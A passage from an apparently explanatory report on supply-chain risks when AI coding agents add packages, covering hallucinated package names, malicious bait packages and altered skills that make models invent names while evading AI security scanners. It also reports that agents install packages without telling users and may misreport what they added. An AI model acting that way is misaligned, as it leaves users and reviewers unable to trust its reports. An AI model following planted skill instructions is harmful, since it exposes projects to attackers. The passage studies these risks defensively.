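| Python | 22.2% | 11.5% | 0 of 8 |
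| JavaScript | 23.4% | 36.1% | 7 of 8 |
| Ruby | 35.1% | 11.7% | 0 of 8 |
| Rust | 38.2% | 13.3% | 1 of 8 |

According to the paper's abstract, retrieval helped in 18 of 32 combinations of model and language, but in the detailed results it beat ordinary generation in 24 and had the lowest rate of any method in 19. Djire and colleagues suspect that the JavaScript failure came from their npm index or its settings, so a team would need to test its own retrieval system before relying on it.

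Asking a model to review and correct its own list reduced the average rate to 25.6%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token and needs no extra computation, reduced it to the same level. Three other, more elaborate methods that adjust the token probabilities did not reduce the average.

All the methods did much worse when the prompt itself named a fake package. With ordinary generation, Mistral 7B's rate for Python rose from 12.4% to 65.6%, and retrieval reduced it only to 41.5%. Djire and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 fake names and got a rate of 71.4% for Python. Raj and Sahu found that the same model proposed the requested fake in only one of ten such prompts, but their test was much smaller and is probably a poor guide to how well the model resists.

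Liu and colleagues' PackMonitor makes it impossible for the model to write an unlisted name after `pip install`. It works as follows:

1. Before the model runs, PackMonitor converts a list of 706,618 PyPI names into a structure that can quickly tell which characters may come next.
2. A parser follows the model's output and does nothing until it sees an install command inside a code block.
3. While the model writes the package name, PackMonitor sets the probability of a token to zero if no listed name could continue that way.
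4. The model can end the name only when it matches a complete entry on the list.

If the model has written `python-date`, for example, it can continue to `python-dateutil` but can't add an ending that produces an unlisted name. The model gives each token v a score ℓ(v) and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(ℓ(v)). PackMonitor sets the score of every forbidden token to −∞, which makes its probability zero.

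In tests with five models of about seven or eight billion parameters, PackMonitor reduced the share of invented names from 3.25–8.39% to zero and made responses take 7% to 28% longer. The zero follows from the design, since the same list determines which names the model may write and which count as invented. A list copied while a fake such as python3-dateutil was in the registry would allow that name. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether the permitted packages were the right ones. When PackMonitor blocks an invented name, it can push the model toward an unrelated package or a lookalike.

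PackMonitor didn't change the models' scores on HumanEval, a test in which they complete short Python functions. This is unsurprising because such problems rarely call for an install command. Retraining DeepSeek-Coder on examples without invented names instead reduced its rate of invented names from 16.14% to 2.66% on Spracklen and colleagues' prompts, but also lowered its HumanEval score from 72.6% to 45.7%.

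PackMonitor doesn't yet cover manifests or complete agent workflows, where agents often add dependencies. It also needs control over the model's token probabilities, which a developer using a hosted model usually doesn't have. That developer can instead use a harness hook to check each install command, but the hook needs to check more than whether the package name exists.

### react-codeshift, a name that spread through skills

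On 14 January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered an unused npm name, react-codeshift. By then 237 GitHub repositories referred to it. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced all those references to one commit from October 2025, which added 47 "skills" to a public collection. A skill is a text file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. At least two of these skills told the agent to run react-codeshift with npx.

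About a hundred of the repositories were forks that kept the file in the same place. One user copied it into more than thirty repositories, and someone translated it into Japanese. None of these people seem to have checked whether the package existed.

Eriksen concludes that a language model invented the name by combining two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. This is plausible, and the commit looks machine-written, but there is no record of a model producing the name, and a person could also have mixed up the two tools. Another Aikido article describes the origin of the skills as a guess.

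The evidence that agents tried to run the package is even weaker. It had about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen registered it, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. Eriksen says that unused packages normally get 60 to 100 downloads at first, from mirrors and security scanners, and then none. Agents are a reasonable explanation for the twelve later downloads, since the only known references to the package were in skills. But the counts don't show who downloaded it, and a few curious developers or late scanners would produce the same numbers.

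The case does show that one unchecked name can reach hundreds of repositories. It also shows a limit of the research on models' own errors, because a model that never hallucinates could still follow such a skill and run the command. npx also runs a package without adding it to `package.json`, so someone who reviews only the manifest wouldn't see it.

### PromptMink, packages that may target agents

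*Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes a campaign that used real packages with plausible functions. Researchers at the security company ReversingLabs, where Pezo works, found more than 300 versions of 60 malicious or supporting packages over seven months. They named the malware PromptMink.

The attackers used two layers of packages, bait and malicious dependencies. The bait packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code themselves. Each listed many popular dependencies, such as axios, and a few malicious ones that stole passwords, keys and other secrets. When npm removed one malicious package in October 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and added it as a dependency of the bait packages, which kept whatever reputation they had built up.

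On 28 February 2026 a commit to openpaw-graveyard, a program that trades cryptocurrency automatically, added @solana-launchpad/sdk, one of the bait packages. The commit lists Claude Opus as a co-author. A month earlier, a bot called Zora had written on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, that it used the same package because the package had a function it needed.

These records show that the package ended up in a project Claude worked on, and that a bot claimed to have used it. The commit's co-author line doesn't show who chose the package. Claude may have found it in a search, or the developer may have asked for it by name. Zora's account comes closer to showing that an agent chose the package itself, but it is only a forum post.

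Pezo infers that the attackers were targeting coding agents, partly because the README files contained long passages praising the packages for very specific jobs. An agent searching for a package to fit its exact task might well pick one of these. But human developers read README files too, and earlier attackers used similar descriptions to fool them. Pezo also writes that the packages deceived agents more successfully than people, but two examples can't establish that without a count of the people who installed the packages. The attribution to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea, is based on similarities to earlier campaigns in servers, targets and methods.

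The bait packages would have passed many of the checks an agent might run. They existed, received regular updates and did what their descriptions said, and no genuine project had a similar name to compare them with. Static analysis of all installed packages was more likely to find the problem, and ReversingLabs, which sells such analysis, had been detecting the malicious package since October 2025.

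### Skills that make models invent more names

The skill that spread react-codeshift contained the wrong name. Researchers have also shown that an attacker can alter a skill to make a model invent more package names, which they call a neutral prompting attack. The altered instructions look harmless, so a language model that reviews the file for malicious intent tends to approve it. Only one of the agent-based security scanners they tested recognized the altered files, and the researchers then found a variation that it missed.

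The alterations also made the invented names more predictable, with 54.4% unique across runs compared with 73.7% normally. An attacker would have fewer names to register, although defenders could look for the same repetition. The altered skills contain no suspicious package name for a reviewer to find, so the names need checking when the agent tries to install them. A registry lookup at that point would stop unregistered names, but not those an attacker has already registered.

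## What else arrives with a package: transitive dependencies and license terms

A package with the right name and a safe version still brings in other packages and a set of license terms, and the manifest usually shows neither. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (Vangala and Malik, 2026) gives the example of pandas, a Python library for tables. An agent that adds pandas to read log files writes one line, but pip also installs numpy, python-dateutil, pytz, tzdata and six, even though nobody chose them.

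### How one import becomes a tree

The resolver looks up the requirements of every package it adds, so a tree can have several levels. For example, pandas needs python-dateutil, which needs a package called six. A Python environment holds only one version of each package, but a JavaScript tree can contain several because npm can install them side by side.

Package managers can print the dependency tree, using `npm ls --all`, `uv tree` or, for Maven, `mvn dependency:tree`. `npm explain <package>` shows which packages required the one named. To see what a new package would add, an agent can install it in a temporary copy of the project and compare the dependency trees before and after.

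One declared dependency often brings in many others. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) cites a comparison of ten package ecosystems in which the median was 8 to 10. Vangala and Malik cite a 2019 study of npm in which a typical package brought in 79 others, maintained by 39 people.

### The trees in agent-written projects

Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 programming tasks, such as converting a file or hashing a password, in each of four languages. They ran the finished projects in clean containers and recorded which packages the agent declared in its first manifest, which the package manager installed, and which the program loaded during a test run. The table leaves out C++, where many libraries leave no trace when the program runs.

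| Average over working projects | Python | Java | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages installed for each one declared | 2.1 | 4.0 | 11.4 |
| Declared packages that the program didn't load | About 5% | About 5% | About 49% |
| Loaded packages that the agent had declared | 71% | 65% | 26% |

The prompt told the agents to list every dependency, "direct and transitive", with exact versions. An agent that did so would have a ratio close to 1 in the first row, so the ratios there show that the agents left out much of the dependency tree. In Python, the packages that programs most often loaded without declaring them were `six` and `python-dateutil`.

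The 49% for JavaScript is less reliable. It comes mainly from Codex and Gemini, since Claude's programs loaded about 93% of the packages it declared. One package, the command-line parser yargs, accounts for 46 of the unused declarations. In Gemini's projects, almost none of the declared packages showed up in the test run, although other packages did. With npm, a program normally reaches a transitive package through a declared one, so the tracing may have missed packages that the programs used.

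The researchers also identified tasks that needed only the standard library. Claude Code declared at least one outside package in 91.8% of them, averaged across the four languages. Codex did so much less often in Python and JavaScript. The prompt may have inflated these rates, because it asked for a dependency file and a README explaining the dependencies, which suggests that the project should have some. By contrast, most of the agents' pull requests to existing repositories that Twist and Zhang studied probably added no dependency.

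Projects written by people also contain unused packages. Vangala and Malik cite a 2021 study of Maven Central that found 75.1% of the dependency relationships it analyzed were unused. Most of those were transitive, and developers had declared only a small share directly. Nobody has given human developers the same 50 tasks, so it isn't clear whether agents are worse.

*AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, an earlier study by the same group (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025), reported an average 13.5-fold increase from declared to runtime dependencies across 300 projects, typically from 3 packages to 37. It counted every package in the JavaScript and Java dependency trees as a runtime dependency, whether or not the program loaded it. Its tasks also included web servers and machine learning pipelines, which need larger libraries. For both reasons, the lower ratios in 2026 don't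 show that agents have improved.

The dependency tree also changes between runs. When Vangala and Malik gave Claude Code each task three times, it never declared the same set of packages in all three runs. On average, the three runs together named between five and six packages, of which at most 0.2 appeared in every run. A company that has reviewed a project's dependencies has to repeat the review if it has the agent regenerate the project.

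### Whether agents compare trees before choosing

Vangala and Malik write that agents show no awareness of how much their declared dependencies bring in. They inferred this from the finished projects and don't report whether any agent looked at a dependency tree before choosing a package. No published study appears to have measured whether agents do this, or counted duplicate packages in agent-written projects.

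Researchers could easily get a first estimate by searching the transcripts from Sharma and colleagues' version experiment for commands such as `npm ls` and `uv tree`, and checking whether the agents ran them before or after the install. A proper experiment would give agents a task that two packages can handle equally well, one with two transitive dependencies and the other with eighty. Researchers would record which package the agent installed, whether it had looked at either dependency tree, and whether it mentioned the difference to the user. The two packages would need to be equally popular, or the agents' usual preference for well-known packages would determine the result.

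### How exposure grows with the tree

Suppose each package has a probability p of a compromise during a year, and the packages are independent. One package stays clean with probability 1 − p, and all n packages stay clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one is compromised is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that each package independently has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a given year. The chance that at least one package is compromised that year is 0.5% in a tree of 5 packages and 18.1%, about 36 times as high, in a tree of 200.

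The packages in a real tree are not independent, because one maintainer may control several of them and a single stolen password can affect them all. If 100 accounts each controlled two of the 200 packages, and each account had a 0.1% chance of being taken over, the chance of at least one compromise would fall to 9.5%. But each incident would affect two packages, so the expected number of compromised packages would stay the same. Attackers can also use secrets stolen through one package to publish malicious versions of another, so compromises come in clusters.

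The probability p also varies by package, because some packages are far more attractive to attackers than others. It varies by project too, because a malicious release can harm only projects that install it. For an existing project, n should count only the packages that the new dependency would add. If pandas is already installed, python-dateutil adds none.

### The LiteLLM compromise

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, the package whose compromise led Karpathy to argue for fewer imports. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* dates version 1.82.7 to 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 to 10:52. Both versions searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. The malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program imported LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 contained a file called `litellm_init.pth`, which Python executes every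 time it starts, so its malicious code could run without any program importing LiteLLM.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and used it to obtain publishing credentials. The same exposure led to malicious versions of another package, telnyx. The attackers uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI and didn't touch the project's source repository. Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library, points out in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* that someone who checked only the code on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

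Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch says 46 minutes, with 46,996 downloads, and PyPI says 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably the best, because PyPI itself blocked the package and says the first report came 79 minutes after the upload, about half an hour after the block time FutureSearch gives. To be safe, users should check anything they installed before 16:00 UTC, the end of the period LiteLLM gives. Dholakia and Jaff report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the bad versions had been deleted by then.

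Many affected projects did not list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. FutureSearch, which builds AI research tools, discovered the attack through a transitive dependency, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). A plugin for the AI code editor Cursor had installed LiteLLM on an engineer's machine, and a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

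FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend directly on LiteLLM. Of these, 2,054 (88%) declared a version range that allowed the malicious releases:

| What the package declared | Packages | Allowed the malicious versions? |
|---|---|---|
| No version limit | 283 | Yes |
| Only a minimum version | 1,388 | Yes |
| A maximum version above 1.82.8 | 383 | Yes |
| A maximum version below 1.82.7 | 74 | No |
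| A pin to a safe version | 209 | No |

The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM through another package, so the real number is higher. But the 88% is the share of packages that would have permitted the malware, and only people who installed or updated during those hours could have received it.

A library's lockfile protects the library's own builds, but not the people who install it. Suppose a library declares `litellm>=1.0` and its lockfile keeps its developers on version 1.82.6. When someone else installs the library, the package manager reads only the declared range and picks the newest release that fits. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installs at the time fetched the latest version this way. Downloads by mirrors and scanners would make that estimate less exact.

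Even the user's own lockfile can't pin the version of a package that is new to the project. An agent that ran `uv add` for such a library that morning could have written the malicious version into the lockfile. Looking up the latest release, which avoids stale versions, would have made things worse here. PyPI recommends combining lockfiles with a waiting period of a few days for new releases.

### What licenses require

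Copyright law generally forbids copying code without permission, and a license gives that permission on conditions. Permissive licenses such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use, including in closed-source products, as long as copies keep the copyright notice and license text. Copyleft licenses also require people who distribute the software to pass on the same freedoms. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL). Version 3 requires anyone who distributes a modified work to "license the entire work, as a whole, under this License" and to make the source code available to recipients.

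The Lesser GPL (LGPL) is milder than the GPL. A closed-source program may use an LGPL library if users can get the library's source and replace the library with their own modified version. The Affero GPL (AGPL) is stricter than the GPL because it also covers people who use a modified program over a network.

A company's obligations therefore depend on what it does with the program. The table gives a simplified version of these obligations for a program that imports the package.

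| Use of the program | MIT | LGPL | GPL | AGPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only inside the company | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing |
| Behind a public website | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | May have to offer visitors the source |
| Copies sold to customers | Include the notice | Provide the library's source and let users replace it | Release the whole program under the GPL | Release the whole program under the AGPL |

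A license's effect also depends on how the code is combined. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, generally treats a program and a library it imports as one combined work. Two separate programs that exchange data through the command line usually count as independent works, even if the same disk image contains both. Courts have rarely had to decide where the boundary lies.

An agent can read a package's license in seconds, but the repository may not show whether the company will sell copies of the program or only run it on its own servers, so the agent may have to ask.

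A license deep in the dependency tree can also block a package whose own license is acceptable. The Python module chardet, which guesses a text's character encoding, had an LGPL license for years, and Python's standard library doesn't accept LGPL code. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, reports that this kept chardet and some modules that depended on it out of the library.

### Checking licenses across a tree

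A license scanner starts from the lockfile or the installed packages, because a manifest omits most of the dependency tree. It reads each package's license field and converts it to a standard identifier, such as `MIT` or `GPL-2.0-only`. Then it compares the identifiers with the user's rules and flags packages that break a rule or have no recognizable license. More thorough scanners also read license files and the comments at the top of source files, since the declared license can be wrong, as it was in ecosyste.ms' record for python-dateutil.

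A list of forbidden licenses isn't always enough. Suppose a volunteer distributes a log viewer as a single executable under `GPL-2.0-only`, which means only version 2 of the GPL. The volunteer asks an agent to make the viewer fetch logs from a server, and the agent adds logfetch, a hypothetical package with an MIT license. Logfetch depends on requests, which has the Apache 2.0 license.

The MIT license causes no difficulty, because its conditions fit within those of the GPL. Apache 2.0 does, because it withdraws its patent permission from anyone who sues over patents in the software, and version 2 of the GPL forbids distributors to add restrictions. The Free Software Foundation therefore considers the two licenses incompatible, and the volunteer can't satisfy both when distributing the executable.

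A scanner that looked only for forbidden licenses would probably approve the whole tree, since an open-source project has no general reason to forbid Apache 2.0. The scanner has to compare each license with the project's own. If the log viewer's license were `GPL-2.0-or-later`, the volunteer could distribute it under version 3, which is compatible with Apache 2.0. Python-dateutil wouldn't cause a conflict, because its users can choose the BSD license instead of Apache 2.0. But a scanner that read "Apache or BSD" as requiring both would report a false conflict.

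### What researchers have tested about licenses

The best-known test of language models and licenses, LiCoEval (ICSE 2025), covers code that models reproduce from their training data. Xu, Gao and colleagues had 14 models write functions and looked for output so similar to existing open-source code that independent creation was implausible. Even the best models produced such code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases. Most models also failed to name the correct license, especially for copyleft code.

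LiCoEval covers licenses that come with copied code, which no manifest would list. An imported package, by contrast, declares its license, so the agent only has to look it up. A model could handle one case well and the other badly. The models in LiCoEval are also at least two years old, and they worked without tools.

*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) examines 12,180 GitHub repositories of software built on language models, along with the models and datasets they use, and finds license conflicts in 52% of these supply chains. Many conflicts involve licenses written for AI models, such as Llama's. The researchers reported 60 of the problems they detected to the projects concerned, which confirmed 11 and fixed 8. The rest may be false alarms or unanswered reports. The study doesn't separate choices made by agents from those made by people.

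The same researchers built a license checker from language models, and it scored up to 89% on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms. Models can therefore analyze licenses fairly well when that is their task. No published experiment appears to have tested whether coding agents do so before installing a package.

Such an experiment could use tasks where a popular package has a copyleft license and a permissive alternative exists. For example, to extract text from PDF files in Python, an agent could choose PyMuPDF (AGPL or a paid license) or pypdf (BSD). Researchers would give the agent the same task in a closed-source product, an internal tool and a GPL project, with files that show how the company distributes each one. They would record the license of every package installed, whether the agent read any license before installing, and whether it warned the user. An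 agent that always picked pypdf would avoid the AGPL's requirements but might have chosen it for other reasons, so researchers would need the transcripts and the comparison between projects to tell whether the license affected the choice.

### Whether a rewrite removes the license

Having a model rewrite a library seems to avoid its dependency tree, but whether it also avoids the license is uncertain, as a dispute over chardet in March 2026 shows. Dan Blanchard, who has made every chardet release since 2012, directed Claude Code to write version 7.0.0, which he published under an MIT license and described as a complete rewrite. Mark Pilgrim, who created the module in 2006, objected that Blanchard had no right to change the license because he knew the original code too well for the new version to count as independent.

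Pilgrim was referring to the clean-room method. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) illustrates it with Compaq's 1982 copy of the IBM BIOS. One team studied IBM's software and wrote a specification, and another wrote new code from the specification alone. The method works because copyright protects how a program is written but not what it does.

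Blanchard admits he had no such separation. He argues that the method is only a way to ensure independent code, and that he can show independence directly. JPlag, a tool for detecting copied code, found at most 1.29% similarity between version 7.0.0 and the previous release, whereas other releases were mostly 80% to 93% similar to each other. He also started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on code under the GPL or LGPL.

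The similarity figures are good evidence against literal copying, but they don't show whether the new code derives from the old. Corbet gives the example of translating chardet into Lisp. The result would have a low similarity score, but most people would still call it a derived work. Willison also found that Claude had consulted one file from the old version, a list of character sets and their properties, and that Claude's training data very likely included chardet.

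In late March, Richard Fontana, who co-wrote GPLv3 and LGPLv3, said he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any protected expression from earlier versions in 7.0.0. This seems the strongest point on Blanchard's side, because a general claim that he and Claude had seen the old code doesn't show what they took from it. Willison leans toward accepting the new license but finds both sides credible. Corbet expects the new license to stand unless Pilgrim takes legal action.

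A license scanner would miss the dispute because it would report the declared license of version 7.0.0, which is MIT. A project that allowed any version of chardet from 5.0 up could have moved from the LGPL to the disputed license through a routine update. A cautious company could stay on version 6 and follow the LGPL's terms.

A developer who asks an agent to recreate one function from a copyleft library is probably in a weaker position than Blanchard, because the agent may open the library's source in the project's own folders and rewrite it. That is closer to Corbet's translation than to writing the function from scratch. The developer could make a claim of independence more credible by giving the agent only the documentation and tests, keeping the library's source out of its reach, and saving the transcript. These steps are unnecessary for a function from an MIT package, which the agent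 can copy if it includes the copyright notice and license text.

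## What tests leave out and what written instructions change

An agent with a shell and network access could run most of the checks described so far. It could search the lockfile for an existing date parser, read a package's license, or send a package's name and version to OSV. Yet some agents in AIDev chose versions with published vulnerabilities when a fixed version was available.

### Why an agent may skip a check

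Users rarely mention dependencies in their requests. Someone who writes "parse dates in these log files" doesn't ask about advisories or licenses, and may not notice that the agent added a package. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs `pip3 install passlib` while building a login feature and doesn't mention it in its reply.

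Checking a package also takes extra steps. An agent can install a date parser with one command. Reading the manifest, the registry entry, the advisories and the dependency tree first might take four more, and the tests would give the same result either way. Skipping the checks is sometimes reasonable, such as when the package is well known and the user will delete the script tomorrow.

When an agent skips a check it should have run, it may have lacked information, an instruction or an incentive. Researchers would need a different experiment to test each explanation.

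| What may be missing | Example | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agent can't reach OSV, or doesn't know that a version is old | Give the same request with and without lookup tools |
| Instruction | The agent could look up the version, but nobody asked it to | Keep the tools the same and add a written rule |
| Incentive | Training never rewarded the agent for looking | Train copies of one model with and without a reward for good dependency choices |

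The models that Wang and colleagues tested without tools clearly lacked information, since giving them a checked version of each library helped far more than giving them a warning. In the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could query Maven Central but still wrote many Java library versions from memory, so lack of access doesn't explain why it did so.

In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) examined what agents do without security instructions. Claude Code and Codex built the same web application in 12 sessions, from prompts that specified the features but not the libraries. Neither agent pinned versions, verified checksums (codes that reveal whether a file has changed) or added integrity checks for the lockfile, but `pip-audit` and `npm audit` found no known-vulnerable dependencies in any session. Not pinning versions may have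 helped the agents get recent releases. Since no session included a written rule about dependencies, the study doesn't show whether one would have changed the agents' behavior.

These explanations can overlap. If an agent checks advisories only when given a written rule, its training may also have lacked an incentive to check them, because a model trained to do so might not have needed the rule.

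### Whether training on tests causes the omission

Developers train coding models partly with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Suppose an attempt earns 1 point if the tests pass, minus 0.01 for each step. An agent that installs a date parser and finishes in 10 steps scores 0.90. An agent that does the same work but takes four more steps for supply-chain checks scores 0.86, so training would favor skipping them. Without the step penalty, both attempts would score 1, and training still wouldn't encourage checking.

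This explanation is a plausible inference, but no published study appears to have tested it. AI companies don't publish their full training rewards, which could include ratings of code quality as well as test results.

Agents look up some things without being told to, as Opus 5.5 usually did with Java versions. Training on tests could produce this habit, because a version that doesn't exist breaks the build. A version with a published vulnerability usually works, so if training on tests is the cause, agents should look up versions much more often than security advisories. Counting both kinds of lookup in the transcripts that Sharma and colleagues published would test this. A large difference would support the explanation but not prove it, since models could also have learned the habit from developers who look up versions more often than advisories.

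### What a passing test suite misses

Tests can also miss problems in how the code behaves. In *Rethinking Software Supply Chains in the Age of Generative Systems*, Singla (2026) had an agent replace npm packages with local code that contained only the functions each repository used. The experiment covered nine packages and 180 package-repository pairs. After the replacement, 99.8% of the checks that had passed before still passed, and 166 of the pairs had no failures.

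However, the tests ran only part of the new code. On average, they covered 92.5% of its lines for the package change-case, but only 28.5% for zod, which checks the format of data, and 25.5% for semver, which compares version numbers. Even so, zod was among the packages with the most consistent results. The tests could not find mistakes in the code they didn't run, which was nearly three quarters of the code that replaced semver.

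Upgrades can also pass a project's tests while changing behavior the tests don't cover, such as the size of a numeric type or the way a function handles errors. *Update from Hell* (2026) describes DEPBENCH, a benchmark of such upgrades from researchers at Monash University and Microsoft. DEPBENCH evaluates whether agents handle an upgrade correctly, but not whether the project needs the package.

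### DepDec-Bench

Singla and colleagues propose a benchmark called DepDec-Bench to score the dependency choices themselves. Each task, from one of four families, would give the agent a fixed copy of a repository and ask for a patch. The benchmark would then run the tests and examine the dependencies, using only the advisories that existed on a set date.

| Task family | Situation | A good patch |
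|---|---|---|
| Reuse-available | The project already has a suitable package | Uses that package |
| Justified-add | The project lacks something it needs | Adds an approved package at a permitted version |
| Avoid-unnecessary | The standard library or the project's own code is enough | Adds nothing |
| Policy-safe selection | The task requires a version change | Chooses a version that has no published vulnerability and that the policy doesn't ban |

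Every task would have two tracks. In one, the prompt includes the dependency policy. In the other, the agent doesn't see a policy, and the benchmark uses its own rules to score the agent's patch.

Suppose an agent has to decrypt log files and sort their entries by date. The project already uses python-dateutil but has no encryption package. The policy allows one new package, example-crypto, and forbids versions with published vulnerabilities. Packages whose names begin with "example" are invented.

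Patch A uses python-dateutil and adds the current version of example-crypto, 3.2.0. Patch B adds another date parser, example-dates, and version 2.4.0 of example-crypto. That version has a known vulnerability, which the maintainers fixed in 3.0.0.

| Measure | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Pass | Pass |
| Reuse of existing packages | Credit for python-dateutil | No credit |
| Unnecessary additions | None | example-dates |
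| Compliance with the list of approved packages | Yes | No, because of example-dates |
| Known vulnerabilities | None | One, in example-crypto 2.4.0 |
| Smallest upgrade that fixes the problem | None needed | Major, from 2.4.0 to 3.0.0 |

A benchmark that only ran the tests would rate the patches equally. DepDec-Bench would favor Patch A on all five of its other measures, but the proposal doesn't specify how to combine the measures into one score. A team would have to decide whether an unnecessary package is worse than a difficult upgrade.

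DepDec-Bench's reuse measure would give credit only if a record of the test run shows that the program used the existing package. This could wrongly credit Patch B if example-dates itself depends on python-dateutil, because python-dateutil would then appear in Patch B's record too. The benchmark would need to check which code loaded the package.

In the track without a stated policy, an agent could choose a respected cryptography library and fail only because the library isn't on a list the agent never saw. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a similar problem in two existing benchmarks of secure code, where some correct programs fail because the tests use values the task doesn't state. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that dependency choices rarely have a single correct answer, and they plan to include both clear-cut and more subjective tasks.

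Comparing the two tracks would show how much stating the policy helps. Singla and colleagues also plan to vary the agents' access to tools, which would show how much the information from those tools matters. They also plan to use pairs of repositories that differ only in whether a suitable package is already present. An agent with good judgment should reuse the package where it is present and consider adding it where it is not. None of these comparisons would show whether training on test results causes agents to skip checks.

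DepDec-Bench still appears to be only a proposal, with no release or results. In a May 2026 thesis, Singla still listed building such benchmarks as future work. *Software Supply Chains are Dead* (Singla and Davis, 2026), which followed in July, is on a different subject, replacing dependencies with generated code.

### Writing rules that someone can check

Developers can give an agent standing instructions in a context file, a text file in the project that the agent reads before each task. Claude Code reads `CLAUDE.md`, and Codex reads `AGENTS.md`. A team can use these files to state its preferences about dependencies.

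OpenSSF's *Security-Focused Guide for AI Code Assistant Instructions* (2025) includes sample text for such files. It recommends "concise, specific, and actionable" instructions. The sample is about a thousand words long and covers everything from passwords to containers, so OpenSSF advises developers to copy only the relevant parts. Irrelevant instructions can lead an agent to write unnecessary or incorrect code.

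Some of the sample's rules about packages are hard to act on. One is "Do not add dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated." A model usually can't detect that it has invented a package name, and the rule includes no way to check. Another instruction is to "run or simulate" security scanners. Running a dependency scanner is useful, but a model can't simulate one reliably, because its training data doesn't include advisories published later.

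Berkeley Lab advises developers to confirm that a package exists, belongs to the intended project, and has plausible maintainers and download history before they run `pip install` or `npm install`. It also advises them to review an agent's lockfile changes as they would any other code.

*Dependency Management*, by the developer jbaruch, tells agents to add a package only if it provides "significant value" over the standard library. Engineers could easily disagree about what counts as significant. The file also requires the manifest to list every package the code imports, which a script can check if it knows which import names belong to which packages.

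A rule such as "use secure packages" has the same weakness as "significant value". A version that someone could check might read:

1. Before adding a package, search the manifest and lockfile for one that already does the job.
2. Add a new package with the package manager's command, without typing a version number.
3. Look up every package and version that this adds to the lockfile in OSV. If an advisory applies, choose a fixed version or ask the user.
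4. In the final message, list each new direct dependency with its version, its license and the date of its latest release.

A reviewer can look for these steps in the transcript and repeat the OSV queries. In April 2026, the user would have learned from the fourth step that python-dateutil's latest release was more than two years old. These rules still can't guarantee that a package is safe. An OSV lookup probably wouldn't have flagged the malicious LiteLLM versions in the first minutes after their release, before anyone had reported them.

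Most evidence on how well security instructions work comes from studies of code, not dependencies. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* cites benchmark results in which a security reminder raised the share of Claude Opus 4.5's programs that were both correct and secure from 56.1% to 68.6%. But the reminder named exactly the weaknesses the tests checked for, so the improvement may not extend to other weaknesses. OpenSSF quotes a study of real C and C++ repositories in which adding a security policy to the prompt improved results by only 1.6 percentage points on average.

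### A planned experiment on instructions

In June 2026 Lulla and colleagues registered a plan to test whether instructions change how often agents import packages. They published the plan before collecting data, so the paper contains no results. They expected the runs to take about a month.

The experiment will give Claude Code and Codex five programming projects: a web server, a file-sharing client similar to BitTorrent, a Unix-style shell, a Redis-like data store and a Kafka-like message broker. Each project has five stages, which the agents will do in both Python and JavaScript. Every stage includes at least one function that the agent could import or write itself. For example, the web server has to parse incoming requests, which the agent could do with the Python package h11 or with its own parser.

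The researchers will vary four kinds of configuration: context files, skills, approval settings, and connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Their nine hypotheses are:

| | What they compare or add | What they expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A context file that favors libraries, one that favors custom code, or no file | Both files change how often agents import packages |
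| 2 | The same instruction in a context file or a skill | The context file has a larger effect |
| 3 | An MCP tool that searches PyPI or npm, or no such tool | Agents with the tool import more packages |
| 4 | Tool calls with or without automatic approval | Without it, agents ask about libraries more often |
| 5 | A preference or an explicit prohibition | Agents follow the prohibition more often |
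| 6 | An instruction to use a library, without naming one | Agents keep choosing the same few libraries |
| 7 | A list of approved or forbidden packages, or no list | Either list changes the choice |
| 8 | An instruction to report all new packages | Agents still leave some out |
| 9 | The same reporting instruction | Agents report some packages that don't exist or that they didn't use |

For the first hypothesis, one context file has the instruction "prefer reusing existing libraries over custom implementations", and the other has the opposite one. For the fifth hypothesis, the stricter version forbids the agent from writing the function itself.

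The last two hypotheses use separate measures. Coverage is the share of the code's new packages that the agent reports to the user. Precision is the share of reported packages that exist and are used in the code. If an agent uses four new packages but reports only two of them, its coverage is 50% and its precision is 100%. If it also reports a package it never used, its precision falls to 67%.

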